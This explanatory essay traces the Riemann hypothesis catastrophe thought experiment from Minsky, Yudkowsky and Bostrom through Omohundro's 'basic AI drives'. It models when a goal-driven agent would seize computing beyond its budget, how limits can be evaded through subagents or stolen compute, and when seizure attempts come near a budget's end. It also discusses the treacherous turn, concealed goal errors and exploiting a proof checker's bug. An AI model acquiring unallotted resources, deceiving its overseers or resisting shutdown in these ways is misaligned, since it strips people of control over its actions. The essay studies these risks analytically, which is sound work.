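# The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe and the language models that solve mathematics

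## What the scenario says and the terms it needs

The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe is a thought experiment in which someone asks a very capable AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The AI works out that more computing power would help, so it turns the matter around it into computers. This kills people, because they and everything they live on are part of that matter. Their deaths are a side effect of the AI's pursuit of the proof and don't result from any hostility toward them.

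In *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a short entry on LessWrong, a web forum where people have long debated AI risk, the AI uses up the whole solar system. In other versions, it uses up only the Earth's resources. The idea may go back to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory.

While the conjecture was open, nobody could compare the scenario with an actual case. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found by working with Claude, the company's language model. Other people had checked it by computer within a day. The catastrophe in the scenario, in which the world is turned into computing hardware, did not happen.

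### The conjecture

A prime number is a whole number above 1 that divides evenly only by itself and 1. The first few are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. Primes thin out as numbers get larger, but they follow no regular pattern. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann observed that their frequency is closely connected to what mathematicians now call the Riemann zeta function, which starts from the series ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + … The input s is a complex number, meaning a point on a flat plane with a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. The series only adds up to a definite value when the horizontal coordinate is above 1, but a standard technique extends the function to the rest of the plane, apart from the point 1. The function equals zero at certain points, called its zeros. Mathematicians call the ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on trivial because they understand them completely. The Riemann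 hypothesis is that all the others lie on the vertical line whose horizontal coordinate is one half. As Anthropic put it in an August 2026 post, each of those zeros adds a finer detail to the sequence of primes. If they all lie on the line, the count of primes strays from its expected value about as little as possible.

Computers had confirmed the pattern for the first ten trillion zeros, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Riemann Hypothesis*, but this is not a proof, because there are infinitely many zeros. A big enough computer might conceivably have refuted the conjecture by finding a single zero off the line, but no computer could have proved it by checking zeros one by one. This matters a little for the thought experiment, because more hardware could help a machine prove the conjecture only indirectly, by letting it search through more possible arguments.

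The Riemann hypothesis was already famous for its difficulty when the scenario was first told. David Hilbert put it on his list of open problems in 1900. A century later the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, set up a $7 million prize fund, divided equally among seven problems. *The Millennium Prize Problems*, by Carlson, Jaffe and Wiles, describes them as classic problems that had resisted solution. An article from the Joint Mathematics Meetings, a large American conference, notes that the Riemann hypothesis was the oldest of the seven and that mathematicians widely considered all seven among the hardest problems in their field. In August 2026, Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, in *Scientific American*, reported that Claude had made significant progress on a related question but could not prove the hypothesis itself.

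The Riemann hypothesis's reputation for difficulty suited a thought experiment, because a hard enough problem gives a machine some reason to acquire a lot of hardware. The subject also suited it, because a theorem about the zeros of a function harms nobody, so whatever goes wrong in the story has to come from how the machine pursues it.

### Goals and agents

The reasoning behind the story uses a few terms, most of them from decision theory and the philosophy of AI. An agent is anything, whether a person or a program, that chooses actions to bring something about.

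A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent wants only because it helps achieve a final goal. A gardener may want roses for their own sake, but she wants a hose only to water them, and she wouldn't miss it if it rained every night. In the scenario, the proof is the final goal, and getting the computers is an instrumental goal.

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to share instrumental goals such as survival and resources. A gardener may have little in common with an army general, but both would like a bigger budget, and both need to stay alive to do their work. Writers on AI apply the same idea to machines. A program that makes paperclips and a program that proves theorems could both use the same power station. The thesis is about what would be useful to most agents, and it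 takes a further argument to show that a particular system will try to get it.

An *expected-utility maximiser* is an agent that always picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest total value, with each outcome's value weighted by its probability. Suppose it values every dollar equally and has to choose between an even chance of $10 and a one-in-ten chance of $60. The first bet is worth $5 on average and the second $6, so it takes the second. It never settles for an option that is merely good enough. An outcome that its values leave out adds nothing to the sum, however much other people care about it.

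An *unbounded goal* is one that more resources can always serve a little better, with no penalty or limit written into it. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is unbounded, and "make a hundred paperclips by Friday for under $5" is not. Proving a theorem doesn't seem unbounded, because the job is over once the proof exists. Anyone who tells the story therefore needs to explain why a task with a natural end would call for a planet's worth of machinery, and the quality of the argument depends a good deal on that explanation.

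The machinery is called *computronium*, a hypothetical material arranged to compute as much as that amount of matter can. If someone could rearrange a kilogram of rock so that no other kilogram of matter would calculate faster, the rock would become computronium. The word dates from around 1991 and the work of Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli at MIT.

### Language models and their budgets

The story specifies almost nothing about its machine beyond a goal and the means to pursue it. The systems that do mathematics in 2026 are a specific kind of program, the *language model*. After training on a vast quantity of text, a language model writes text of its own by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Claude is one example. Developers count a model's output in *tokens*, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word, so a 1,500-word essay is about 2,000 tokens.

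A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out long chains of working before it answers. For example, 391 looks prime, and a model that answers immediately may well say that it is. A reasoning model writes out the trial divisions and finds that 391 is 17 × 23. In much of this training, the model tries a problem, a grader scores the result, and the training process adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Each attempt is called an *episode*, which ends when the result is scored.

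Long chains of working cost money, because every token takes computing time. A *compute budget* is the limit people set beforehand on the computing power, tokens or time a model can use for a task, such as two million tokens and one night on a rented machine. Within its budget, a model may start copies of itself, called *subagents*, to do parts of the task. For the August 2026 attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic reported a total of 31 million output tokens and, in the second of two sessions, about 60 subagents. These subagents refereed one another's work. At three quarters of a word per token, the output would be about 23 million words, though part of it was computer code. The 31 million tokens are what the model used, not its budget.

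### What Lean does

A model that writes millions of words about a theorem could make a mistake anywhere in them, and no referee wants to read them all. *Lean* is a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs as code, so that a computer can check whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results in the system. This is a far stricter test than asking a second language model whether the argument looks convincing, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*.

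The strictness comes from a small component called the kernel. Every proof must pass its checks, whether a person or a program wrote it. The kernel can have bugs, so Lean's developers recommend exporting a finished proof and running it through several other checkers, since they probably won't share the same bug. Breitner (2026), who wrote one of these checkers, gives this account in *Riemann con leche*.

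None of this settles whether the code states the theorem people had in mind, since a flawless proof of a subtly different statement would pass every checker. The proof of November 2026 made both difficulties acute because it ran to 17 million lines. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), explain how they dealt with both difficulties. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that specialists had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Volunteers then ran the exported proof through several checkers, including two that have been formally proved, assuming ordinary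 set theory, never to accept a false proof. This made the result certain quickly, without anyone reading the 17 million lines, but Lean does not explain why the theorem is true.

Lean is interesting for the thought experiment because it gives a prover a definite signal that the work is finished, and a prover could try to cheat to get that signal. Breitner recalls that in 2026, as AI-written proofs grew longer, some people began to wonder whether an AI agent might look for a bug in Lean's checker and exploit it instead of writing the proof. He calls the worry theoretical because he had not seen an agent try this unless explicitly asked to.

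### Spending and taking

*Resource-seeking* means taking, or trying to get, compute, access, time or money that the task-giver did not allot. Using up an allotted budget does not count, so heavy hardware use alone does not make a language model solving hard mathematics a mild case of the scenario.

A model is resource-seeking when it takes resources that nobody offered it, whatever the amount. Suppose a laboratory gives a model ten million tokens to work on a conjecture, and the model uses them all without getting a result. That is an expensive failure, but the model has not sought resources. If the model finds a password for an idle server in another department halfway through and moves part of its search there, that is resource-seeking, even if the extra computing is trivial and nobody else wanted the server that night. The machine in the story also takes what it was not given, which is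 different from a company choosing to spend a million dollars of its own money on computing for one theorem.

### Forecast, argument or warning

How much the proof of November 2026 counts against the story depends on what kind of claim the story is. Some people may read it as a forecast that a capable enough AI, if asked for this proof, will take over the planet. A forecast can be checked against events, and the most relevant event so far is evidence against this one. A defender could still reply that the machine in the story works towards the proof by itself, whereas Alpöge worked alongside Claude, or that Claude may not have been "capable enough".

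A conditional argument is harder to refute. The argument is roughly that if an agent maximises expected utility, has the wrong kind of goal and is able to seize the world's hardware, it will do so. One AI system proving a theorem without seizing hardware does not refute this, because the system may not meet those conditions. Testing the argument means checking whether each step follows. Whether it applies to the AI systems people build is a separate question, which depends on whether they meet the conditions.

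The LessWrong entry presents the story as a "failure of Friendliness", using an early name for the property of an AI that is good for people. On this reading, the story warns designers about a mistake they could make. The warning can be true even if the accident never happens, since designers may have taken care or built a different sort of machine for other reasons. But it loses most of its value if the fault never appears in real systems at any scale. The relevant evidence is therefore much smaller in scale than the catastrophe, and consists of what models do during ordinary tasks when the budget is running out and an unguarded machine is within reach.

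## Who told the story and what each author claimed, 2001 to 2014

The story appeared in four works between 2001 and 2014. Whether it is a forecast, an argument or a warning depends partly on the author. The authors gave the AI slightly different tasks, imagined different kinds of AI, and differed in how sure they were that anything like the story would happen.

### The remark credited to Minsky

Many accounts credit the story to Marvin Minsky, but no first-hand source has turned up. The credit goes back to one sentence in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. A LessWrong post, *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, reproduces the passage from the third edition (2009). Russell and Norvig write that Minsky "once suggested" that a program built to settle the Riemann hypothesis might seize all of the Earth's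 resources to get better supercomputers for the job. They don't say when or where he suggested this.

Later writers add no independent evidence for crediting Minsky. The philosopher Nick Bostrom credited him in a 2014 book but cited the same textbook. The LessWrong entry credits Minsky only with a "possibly", and adds that his phrasing was slightly different.

The date is uncertain too. Some accounts give 2003, the year of the textbook's second edition. But in the 2009 text the remark opens with "Similarly" and follows a sentence about a 2008 paper by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who argued that even a harmless-looking chess program could endanger society. The passage in that form can't be older than 2008. The matching chapter of the earlier edition, *Philosophical Foundations*, already listed the end of the human race among six risks of developing AI, so Minsky's remark would have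 fit there, but 2009 is the earliest date the familiar wording supports. Minsky may have made the remark decades earlier, in which case he was probably the first to tell the story, but at least two other people got it into print before 2009.

The sentence makes a modest claim about something that "might" happen. It doesn't explicitly mention deaths, though people would hardly survive the loss of all the Earth's resources. Russell and Norvig name three ways in which an AI system could be more dangerous than ordinary software. It could misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that isn't happening. It could have a badly chosen utility function, the formula it uses to rate outcomes. For example, a system built to minimise human suffering might conclude that it should kill everyone. Or its learning could turn it into something that nobody intended. Minsky's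 remark comes in the discussion of learning, where they conclude that even a program meant only to play chess or prove theorems needs safeguards if it can learn and alter itself.

This is a slightly odd place for the story, because in the other tellings the machine doesn't have to change itself at all. In Bostrom's versions, the trouble comes from the goal people gave the machine at the start, which would fit better under badly chosen utility functions.

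### Subgoal stomp

The story already had its name eight years before that edition, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length proposal for designing an AI that would be good for people. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is an American writer on AI who had recently co-founded a small AI research institute. Under the label "The Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", he describes someone asking an AI to solve the problem. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computronium as a step towards the answer, which exterminates humanity.

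Yudkowsky doesn't mention Minsky in this passage. He presents the case as an example of one of the failures people most often asked him about, so the general worry was already circulating in 2001. According to LessWrong's edit history, a contributor added the LessWrong entry so that an updated version of his *Creating Friendly AI* could link to it, and later changed "solve" to "prove".

Yudkowsky calls the error a *subgoal stomp*. He uses "supergoal" for a final goal and "subgoal" for an instrumental one. In a subgoal stomp, an agent pursues a subgoal in a way that wrecks the supergoal it was supposed to serve. Selling your car to pay for petrol is an example. Yudkowsky compares the error to putting your shoes on before your socks.

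Yudkowsky is describing a Friendly AI, whose final goals include doing what people ask of it. It pursues the proof only because somebody requested it, and it seeks computing power only to find the proof. Converting the solar system would be a mistake by the AI's own standards, because it would kill the person who requested the proof and everyone else the AI was supposed to help.

Yudkowsky suggested that such a capable machine might make this blunder because it didn't look far enough ahead, either because it spent too little computation on checking the consequences or because it knew too little to foresee them. Part of his answer was a test that takes little computation. An AI can't think through every effect of every small action, but it can estimate how many grams of matter an action will affect and think hard about anything large, such as rebuilding the solar system. He also considered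 that the test might miss a huge action if the AI carried it out as a great many tiny ones, each too small to prompt closer checking. He called this "autonomic blindness", and his personal estimate was that no AI capable of harming even one person would suffer from it.

He also argued that an AI makes fewer mistakes as it gets smarter, and that one smart enough to turn the solar system into computronium is smart enough to notice that doing so isn't Friendly. In an earlier section on honest errors, he wrote that it seemed obvious to him that a superintelligent AI, one far more intelligent than any human, would not make the "blindingly obvious mistakes" that disaster scenarios usually feature. But he added that this was not the "conservative" assumption. He wrote that designers should plan for an AI powerful enough to do damage but not smart enough to avoid it, and that such an AI should put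 off any risky action until it has improved, even if that takes years.

Yudkowsky ended his answer by predicting that developers would see about a hundred innocent mistakes before one that damaged an AI's Friendliness, and several dozen crashes beyond repair before one that destroyed it. If errors like the subgoal stomp were a serious problem, plenty of harmless ones would turn up in the laboratory first, and "we won't be blindsided by a Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe". No other early author made a claim about the scenario that is so easy to check against later events. He also described the opposite case, which he called the Nightmare Scenario, in which an immature AI that can rewrite itself makes an innocent error that flattens its whole goal system. Nobody notices, and the effects appear only once the AI is clever enough to hide them.

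This reassurance doesn't cover an AI whose final goal is the proof. By its own standards, such an AI makes no mistake when it kills people to get the proof, and more intelligence only makes it better at doing so. Yudkowsky discusses this case separately. He says that making the Riemann hypothesis an AI's direct supergoal, perhaps its only one, would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", among other failings, but he doesn't argue that the AI would hold back.

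Yudkowsky also explained what the fool gets wrong. A person who wants a proof wants it for some further reason, so the proof is a subgoal, and her larger goals limit what she will do to get it. She needs somebody to be alive to read it, and she doesn't want it badly enough to kill six billion people. If she gives the AI the proof as a supergoal, those limits don't come with it. Yudkowsky thought that subtler forms of this error were common, especially among people who hoped to "control" AIs or who still thought of them as tools. They expected a bare order to be safer because it left less room for interpretation, but he thought this made it more dangerous.

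A few pages later Yudkowsky called the conversion of matter into computronium a "convergent" subgoal, an early statement of instrumental convergence. The subgoal appeals to any generic AI whose goal could be served even slightly better by massive computing power, as long as nothing in its goals gives weight to the way things are now. Yudkowsky did not think this doomed the project. He wrote that a subgoal has no "magical powers" in a particular mind just because it is common among possible minds, and that an AI that cares about people would not adopt this one. He also allowed for goals that nothing can undo once they are achieved, which would leave an AI with no further reason to exist. A correct proof seems to be such a goal, but the AI could still take the solar system apart before finding it.

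### From an unnamed problem to paperclips

Bostrom (2002) told the story in a journal article, *Existential Risks*, which catalogues ways in which humanity could die out or permanently lose most of its potential. One is "badly programmed superintelligence", and his example is an AI told to solve an unnamed mathematical problem. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into "a giant calculating device" and in the process kills the person who asked. Bostrom gives the same diagnosis as Yudkowsky, that somebody has mistakenly promoted a subgoal to a supergoal, and refers the reader to Yudkowsky's draft for further analysis.

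Bostrom leaves out the Friendly AI that fails to look ahead and keeps only the AI with the wrong final goal, a danger he takes much more seriously than Yudkowsky had. He lists the possible causes of sudden extinction roughly in order of probability. Badly programmed superintelligence comes fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, and just before genetically engineered germs.

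Bostrom offered this ranking tentatively, as a basis for discussion. He placed the whole category of superintelligences with badly chosen goals fourth, and the mathematical problem was only an example. In this passage he assumed, without arguing for it, that the AI's intellectual advantage would give it the power to annihilate humankind.

A year later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom described a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. A proof, unlike paperclips, uses almost no matter, so in the mathematical story all the destruction comes from the machinery.

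### Infrastructure profusion

Bostrom returned to the mathematical version in *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought these arguments to a wide public. This time he named the conjecture and used Yudkowsky's label. The AI's final goal is "evaluating the Riemann hypothesis", so a disproof would satisfy the goal as well as a proof. The AI pursues this goal by turning the solar system into computronium, including the atoms in the bodies of the people who once cared about the answer.

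The example illustrates what Bostrom calls *infrastructure profusion*, in which an agent turns large parts of the reachable universe into infrastructure for some goal and, as a side effect, prevents humanity from ever realising most of what it could have valued. He distinguishes this from *perverse instantiation*, in which an AI satisfies the wording of its goal in a way its programmers never intended. An AI told to make us smile might paralyse our facial muscles into permanent grins. The Riemann hypothesis example doesn't involve perverse instantiation, because the AI delivers the valid proof its makers wanted, and the proof itself is harmless. The paperclip story can involve both failures, because the harm may come from the factories or from the number of paperclips.

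Bostrom is describing a superintelligence that maximises expected utility and has a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it is so far ahead of everyone else that nobody can stop it. He makes exceptions for some AIs, such as one with an unusual kind of motivation system or one whose final goal penalises plans that affect too much of the world. Otherwise, he thinks, even a goal that sounds limited can lead to unlimited expansion, because the AI can never be completely certain that it has achieved the goal.

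Bostrom also answers the objection that a very intelligent machine would realise this isn't what people meant. Discussing an AI with the goal of making people happy, he writes that it may well realise this, but that its final goal is what the programmers wrote down, so it will care about what they meant only as far as that helps with the goal. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument that a smart enough AI would notice the harm, because the two men are describing different machines. Noticing the harm is enough to stop Yudkowsky's AI because it already has the goal of doing what people ask, while Bostrom's lacks that goal and can carry on.

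Yudkowsky and Bostrom seem to disagree about warning signs. Yudkowsky's 2001 account suggests that a run of small accidents would come before any large one. Bostrom argues in 2014 that an AI may cooperate while it is weak, and more so as it gets smarter, and then turn on people once it is strong enough to win, which he calls the *treacherous turn*. He remarks in a note that if an AI misbehaves during development, something is clearly wrong, but good behaviour doesn't show that all is well. He adds that a catastrophe of this size could happen only if the people building the AI had already succeeded at a great deal, and that nobody would get a chance to try again, so it will happen either once or never.

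Bostrom attaches no probability or date to the Riemann example. In the same chapter he says that his cases of perverse instantiation are "only meant as illustrations", and he has explained that he doesn't think the paperclip scenario will necessarily happen as described. It illustrates the danger of creating a superintelligence without knowing how to make it safe. There is no sign that he took the Riemann version any more literally. He does assert with confidence that designers will find it much easier to convince themselves that they have a solution than to find one, but he doesn't say that infrastructure profusion is unavoidable.

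### Three readings

None of the four works predicts that every capable AI given this task would behave this way. The short LessWrong entry comes closest, because it describes the AI only as one asked for a proof, but it still presents the scenario as a hypothetical failure. Russell and Norvig's sentence about Minsky gives almost as little detail, but it contains the word "might", and they follow it with a condition about programs that can learn and alter themselves. Yudkowsky argued directly against the prediction. In his account, a well-designed AI treats the proof as one request among many, and the request doesn't give it a new final goal. Readers who know the story only in outline can easily miss this difference between asking an AI for a proof and building an AI whose only goal is to find one.

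*Superintelligence* is the main source for the conditional argument about agents with unbounded goals. Yudkowsky came close to this argument thirteen years earlier in his remarks on convergent subgoals, but he added the condition that nothing in the agent's goals protects what already exists. Both authors assume for the sake of argument that the agent is powerful. Settling the Riemann hypothesis has a natural end, so the argument applies to it only if Bostrom is right that such an agent would always find some use for more certainty.

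Finally, the story can be a warning about how people specify goals. Designers who write down only the result they want leave out everything they were taking for granted. This reading has the widest support. Bostrom needed nothing more from the example in 2002, and this warning was again his main concern in 2014. Yudkowsky explained the mistake most clearly, although he thought hardly anyone would make it so crudely. Russell and Norvig also drew a warning from the story, but theirs concerns safeguards for programs that change themselves and would apply even if the original goal were well written.

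## The argument for seizing computers, step by step, 2008 to 2014

The conditional argument in Bostrom's 2014 book draws on work that he and Omohundro had published over the previous six years. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), which appeared in print in February 2008, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", including a drive to acquire resources. Omohundro defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) kept the idea but disliked the word, because it suggests an inner urge. His example was filing a tax return, which is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people, though nobody would normally say that people have a drive to do it.

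None of these works sets out the argument as numbered steps for a theorem prover, but it goes roughly like this:

1. The AI is an expected-utility maximiser, and its final goal is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.
2. More computing power raises its chance of finding a proof.
3. Nothing else has any weight in its goal, so neither harm to people nor the amount of computing it uses counts against a plan.
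4. It can get more computing power than its owners gave it.
5. So it takes the computing power.

### Support for the premises

Bostrom supports the first premise with what he calls the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He thought it was probably technically easier to build a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi than one whose goals include human welfare. The thesis implies that the AI in the story is possible, but not that anyone will build it.

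It also doesn't show that the AI will be a maximiser. Omohundro gave a reason for expecting this in a conference talk of March 2008, which he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Suppose a system prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will keep travelling in circles, wasting time and energy. An AI that can redesign itself would try to remove such weaknesses, and according to a theorem from economics, an agent without them behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. Omohundro said he didn't care whether the system was built from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else, because the same pressures apply to all of them.

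Bostrom was less sure about this step. He saw no general reason for an agent to remove every inconsistency, because removing them takes effort and the agent may lose very little by keeping those it doesn't expect anyone to exploit. The first premise is therefore more plausible for a machine that keeps rewriting itself than for capable programs in general.

The second premise requires only a small gain from extra computing. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, wrote that more resources can usually produce better outcomes. The Alignment Forum's *Computronium* (2012), a short encyclopedia entry, adds the condition that more computing power must make the system better at pursuing its goal. A prover stuck for lack of a new idea might gain very little from a second data centre, but the argument still holds as long as the prover gains something and taking the data centre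 has no downside for it.

Omohundro's example for the third premise is a chess robot that is rewarded for winning as many games as possible against good players. Faster computers would help it win, as would money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. If somebody keeps trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill that person, since its goal gives no negative weight to murder. Omohundro also described a "resource balance principle", under which an agent moves resources to wherever an extra unit adds the most expected utility. For an agent that cares only about a proof, a hospital's computers add nothing while they serve the hospital, so under this principle it would move them all to the proof.

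The fourth premise is that a superintelligence has the mental and physical means to control any resources on Earth, including people. It is the hardest to satisfy, and *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's central argument, lists it as a separate assumption. Bostrom had already noted in 2012 that this isn't true of every agent. More resources may not be worth the effort to an agent that lacks the technology to acquire them easily, or that has to compete with others as powerful as itself.

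These qualifications matter because Bostrom, in stating instrumental convergence, goes in a single sentence from what would be useful to many agents to what they are likely to pursue, and a useful thing can still be too expensive or too dangerous to get. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the use of instrumental convergence to argue that AI systems will seek power. *AI prediction case study 5* assesses Omohundro's paper as a prediction. It treats the paper's thesis, which no experiments supported, as a claim about generic AI designs that relies on philosophical and mathematical arguments.

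### How much computing is enough

A simple model shows how much the argument depends on the third premise. Suppose a proof is worth 1 to the agent and no proof is worth 0. Suppose also that if the agent uses c units of computing power (the unit is arbitrary), its chance of finding a proof is 1 − e^(−c), where e is about 2.718. The chance rises steeply at first, then flattens out, and never reaches 100%. One unit gives a 63% chance, two units give 86.5%, and ten units give 99.995%.

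An agent that loses nothing by using more computing will always seek more. With c units of computing, its chance of failing to find a proof is e^(−c), or about one in 22,000 at ten units. More computing always reduces this chance, though by smaller and smaller amounts. If the agent could remove the remaining risk by taking apart the solar system, it would do so, because that would serve its goal, which places no value on the solar system.

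If the goal includes a penalty of 0.01 per unit of computing power, the agent maximises 1 − e^(−c) − 0.01c. It adds computing power until the marginal benefit, e^(−c), falls to 0.01, which happens at c = ln 100, or about 4.6 units.

| Computing used | Chance of a proof (also its value with no cost) | Value with a cost of 0.01 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 63.2% | 0.622 |
| 2 units | 86.5% | 0.845 |
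| 4.6 units | 99.0% | 0.944 |
| 10 units | 99.995% | 0.900 |
| 100 units | almost 100% | 0.000 |

The agent that pays for its computing accepts a 1% chance of failure. At 100 units it would be no better off than if it had never started. Even a cost ten thousand times smaller, one millionth per unit, would make the agent stop at about 13.8 units, only three times as many. The increase is this small because of the shape of the curve. If the chance of success rose more slowly, more computing would be justified.

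A harder problem affects the two agents differently. Suppose the problem takes ten times as much computing for the same chance of success. The agent with a penalty of 0.01 per unit of computing now uses about 23 units and stops at a 90% chance. If the problem is a hundred times harder, the first unit adds slightly less than 0.01 to the chance of success, so this agent doesn't begin. The agent with no penalty never gives up, and it needs a hundred times as much computing to reach the same confidence. A very hard problem therefore leads to a catastrophe only if the agent has no penalty for using computing.

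Bostrom argued that an agent that values resources less the later they arrive would still keep expanding, because it would discount the future costs of expansion by the same factor as the future gains. A firm deadline does more to limit expansion. *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests that short time horizons make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable than working directly on the problem. An agent that cares only about having a proof by Friday has no use for a computer factory that takes a year to build, but it could still use other people's servers right away.

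### A limit in the goal and a limit in the world

Suppose the owners want the agent to use no more than two units. They can write this limit into the goal, so that a proof is worth 1 if the agent used two units or fewer and nothing if it used more. Using two units is then worth 0.865 to the agent and using ten is worth nothing, so it has no reason to take the other eight, even if they are unguarded.

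Alternatively, the owners can leave the goal alone and rent only two units. A proof is still worth 1 to the agent however it gets one, and finding eight more units would raise its chance of success from 86.5% to 99.995%. The agent therefore has a reason to get past the two-unit limit, which is not part of its goal.

Omohundro made a similar point about attempts to stop an AI from improving itself. If changing its own code would serve its goals, the AI will treat an operating system that denies it access to that code as a problem to solve. He thought even a built-in revulsion at changing itself might not work, because the AI could build another agent to do the work for it. The same loophole would weaken a limit on computing. If the goal counts only the units of computing that the agent uses directly, the agent can start a second program, or persuade a person to run the calculation, without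 exceeding the limit.

A resource cost can fail in the same way. If it covers only what the agent spends from its owners' account, the agent will prefer stolen computing, which adds nothing to the cost. A commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a forum post about Bostrom's 2012 paper, proposed a resource cost as the simplest remedy for endless expansion and specified that it should also apply to any agents the AI gets to act for it.

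An instruction can be either kind of limit. To an agent that cares only about the proof, "Use no more than two units" is just a fact about the world. It might obey to avoid being switched off, but it would stop as soon as it safely could. For an agent whose final goal is to do what people ask, like the one Yudkowsky described in 2001, the same instruction changes which outcomes satisfy its goal. Someone who sees both agents obey can't tell which is which.

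### When seizing computers might fail

In the model so far, the agent can take computing power safely. Suppose instead that its allotted budget gives it a 30% chance of a proof, that seized computers would give it a 99% chance, and that its owners switch it off if a seizure fails, leaving it no chance. If a seizure succeeds with probability q, attempting one gives the agent a 0.99q chance of a proof. This is better than the 0.30 chance from staying within the budget only if q is greater than 0.30 ÷ 0.99, or about 30%.

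The threshold depends on the budget. If the budget gives a 90% chance of a proof, the agent should attempt a seizure only if it is at least 91% sure of success. If the budget gives a 1% chance, the threshold falls to about 1%. If the budget gives no chance, any prospect of success is enough, since the agent has nothing to lose.

Such an agent therefore has the strongest incentive to take more resources when it can't do the task with those it was given. This can be tested without building a superintelligence. A system that behaves like this agent should take resources more often as the task gets harder relative to its budget, even if its instructions and its access to other machines stay the same. Some tests of real models have included tasks with no legitimate solution, where this incentive should be strongest.

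An agent that can wait can use up its budget first and attempt a seizure only if that fails. Suppose a seizure has an even chance of succeeding. Attempting it straight away gives the agent about a 50% chance of a proof. Waiting raises that to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.99, or about 65%, assuming that the opportunity is still there and that the first failure doesn't make the problem look any harder. The model therefore predicts good behaviour early in a task and seizure attempts near the end of the budget.

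The 30% threshold applies only if the agent loses its original 30% chance when the attempt fails. If the owners block the seizure but let the agent carry on with its original budget, it keeps that chance, so even a poor chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, applied this reasoning to conflict between AIs and humanity. He argued that the drives are less threatening when an AI could plausibly, but not confidently, defeat humanity, because a lower chance of winning gives it less reason to fight. One remedy he discussed is a credible commitment to narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning. In the example, people could narrow the gap by giving the agent a larger budget. Raising its chance of an honest proof from 30% to 60% would double the confidence it needs before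 seizing computers becomes the better choice.

Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* used decision theory to examine what agents with randomly selected desires would tend to do, and found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance. This bias could push a theorem prover towards seizing computers or away from it. Extra computers leave less to chance once the agent has them, but trying to take them may be riskier than working within its budget. An agent certain of winning doesn't face this trade-off, and Bostrom's superintelligence is close to being such an agent.

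### Doubt about a finished proof

An agent that has found a proof might still have reason to acquire resources. Bostrom's argument for this begins with a footnote in his 2012 paper about an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. Once it had made them, it could use spare resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Bostrom accepted that the benefits of testing would shrink rapidly, but argued that the agent would keep testing, and keep acquiring resources for the tests, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

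In *Superintelligence* he tried several ways of making the goal more modest. An agent told to make at least a million paperclips would keep making more, in case it had miscounted. One told to make exactly a million would stop there but would count them over and over. A range of 999,000 to 1,001,000 doesn't help, because the agent can't be completely sure that it has hit it. Its memories might be false, or it might have hallucinated the whole job. It could even build computronium to think more clearly about how it might have failed. In each case, the goal is easier to satisfy, but the agent still maximises the probability of having satisfied it.

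The argument also applies to theorems. Suppose the agent has a proof and thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that it contains a mistake. Suppose also that each round of checking removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, and that the agent repairs any mistake it finds. The first round is worth 0.0009 to the agent, the second 0.00009, and so on without end. If checking has no downside for the agent, it never stops.

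But the agent does stop if effort carries even a tiny penalty. If the penalty for each round is one millionth of the value of a proof, the first three rounds are worthwhile and the fourth isn't, because it would add only 0.0000009 of that value. Bostrom's 2012 footnote allows for this, since it applies only if there is "no relevant cost to the agent". The penalty has to matter to the agent itself, though. One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* objected that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped optimising. That may be a good reason for the owners to switch the machine off, but not for the machine to stop by itself.

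If the goal limits how much computing the agent may use, it also ends the checking, because checking uses computing. Bostrom's modest goals limit the number of paperclips but not the resources the agent may use to make or count them. "Find one proof" has the same weakness, which adding "with no more than two units of computing, checks included" fixes.

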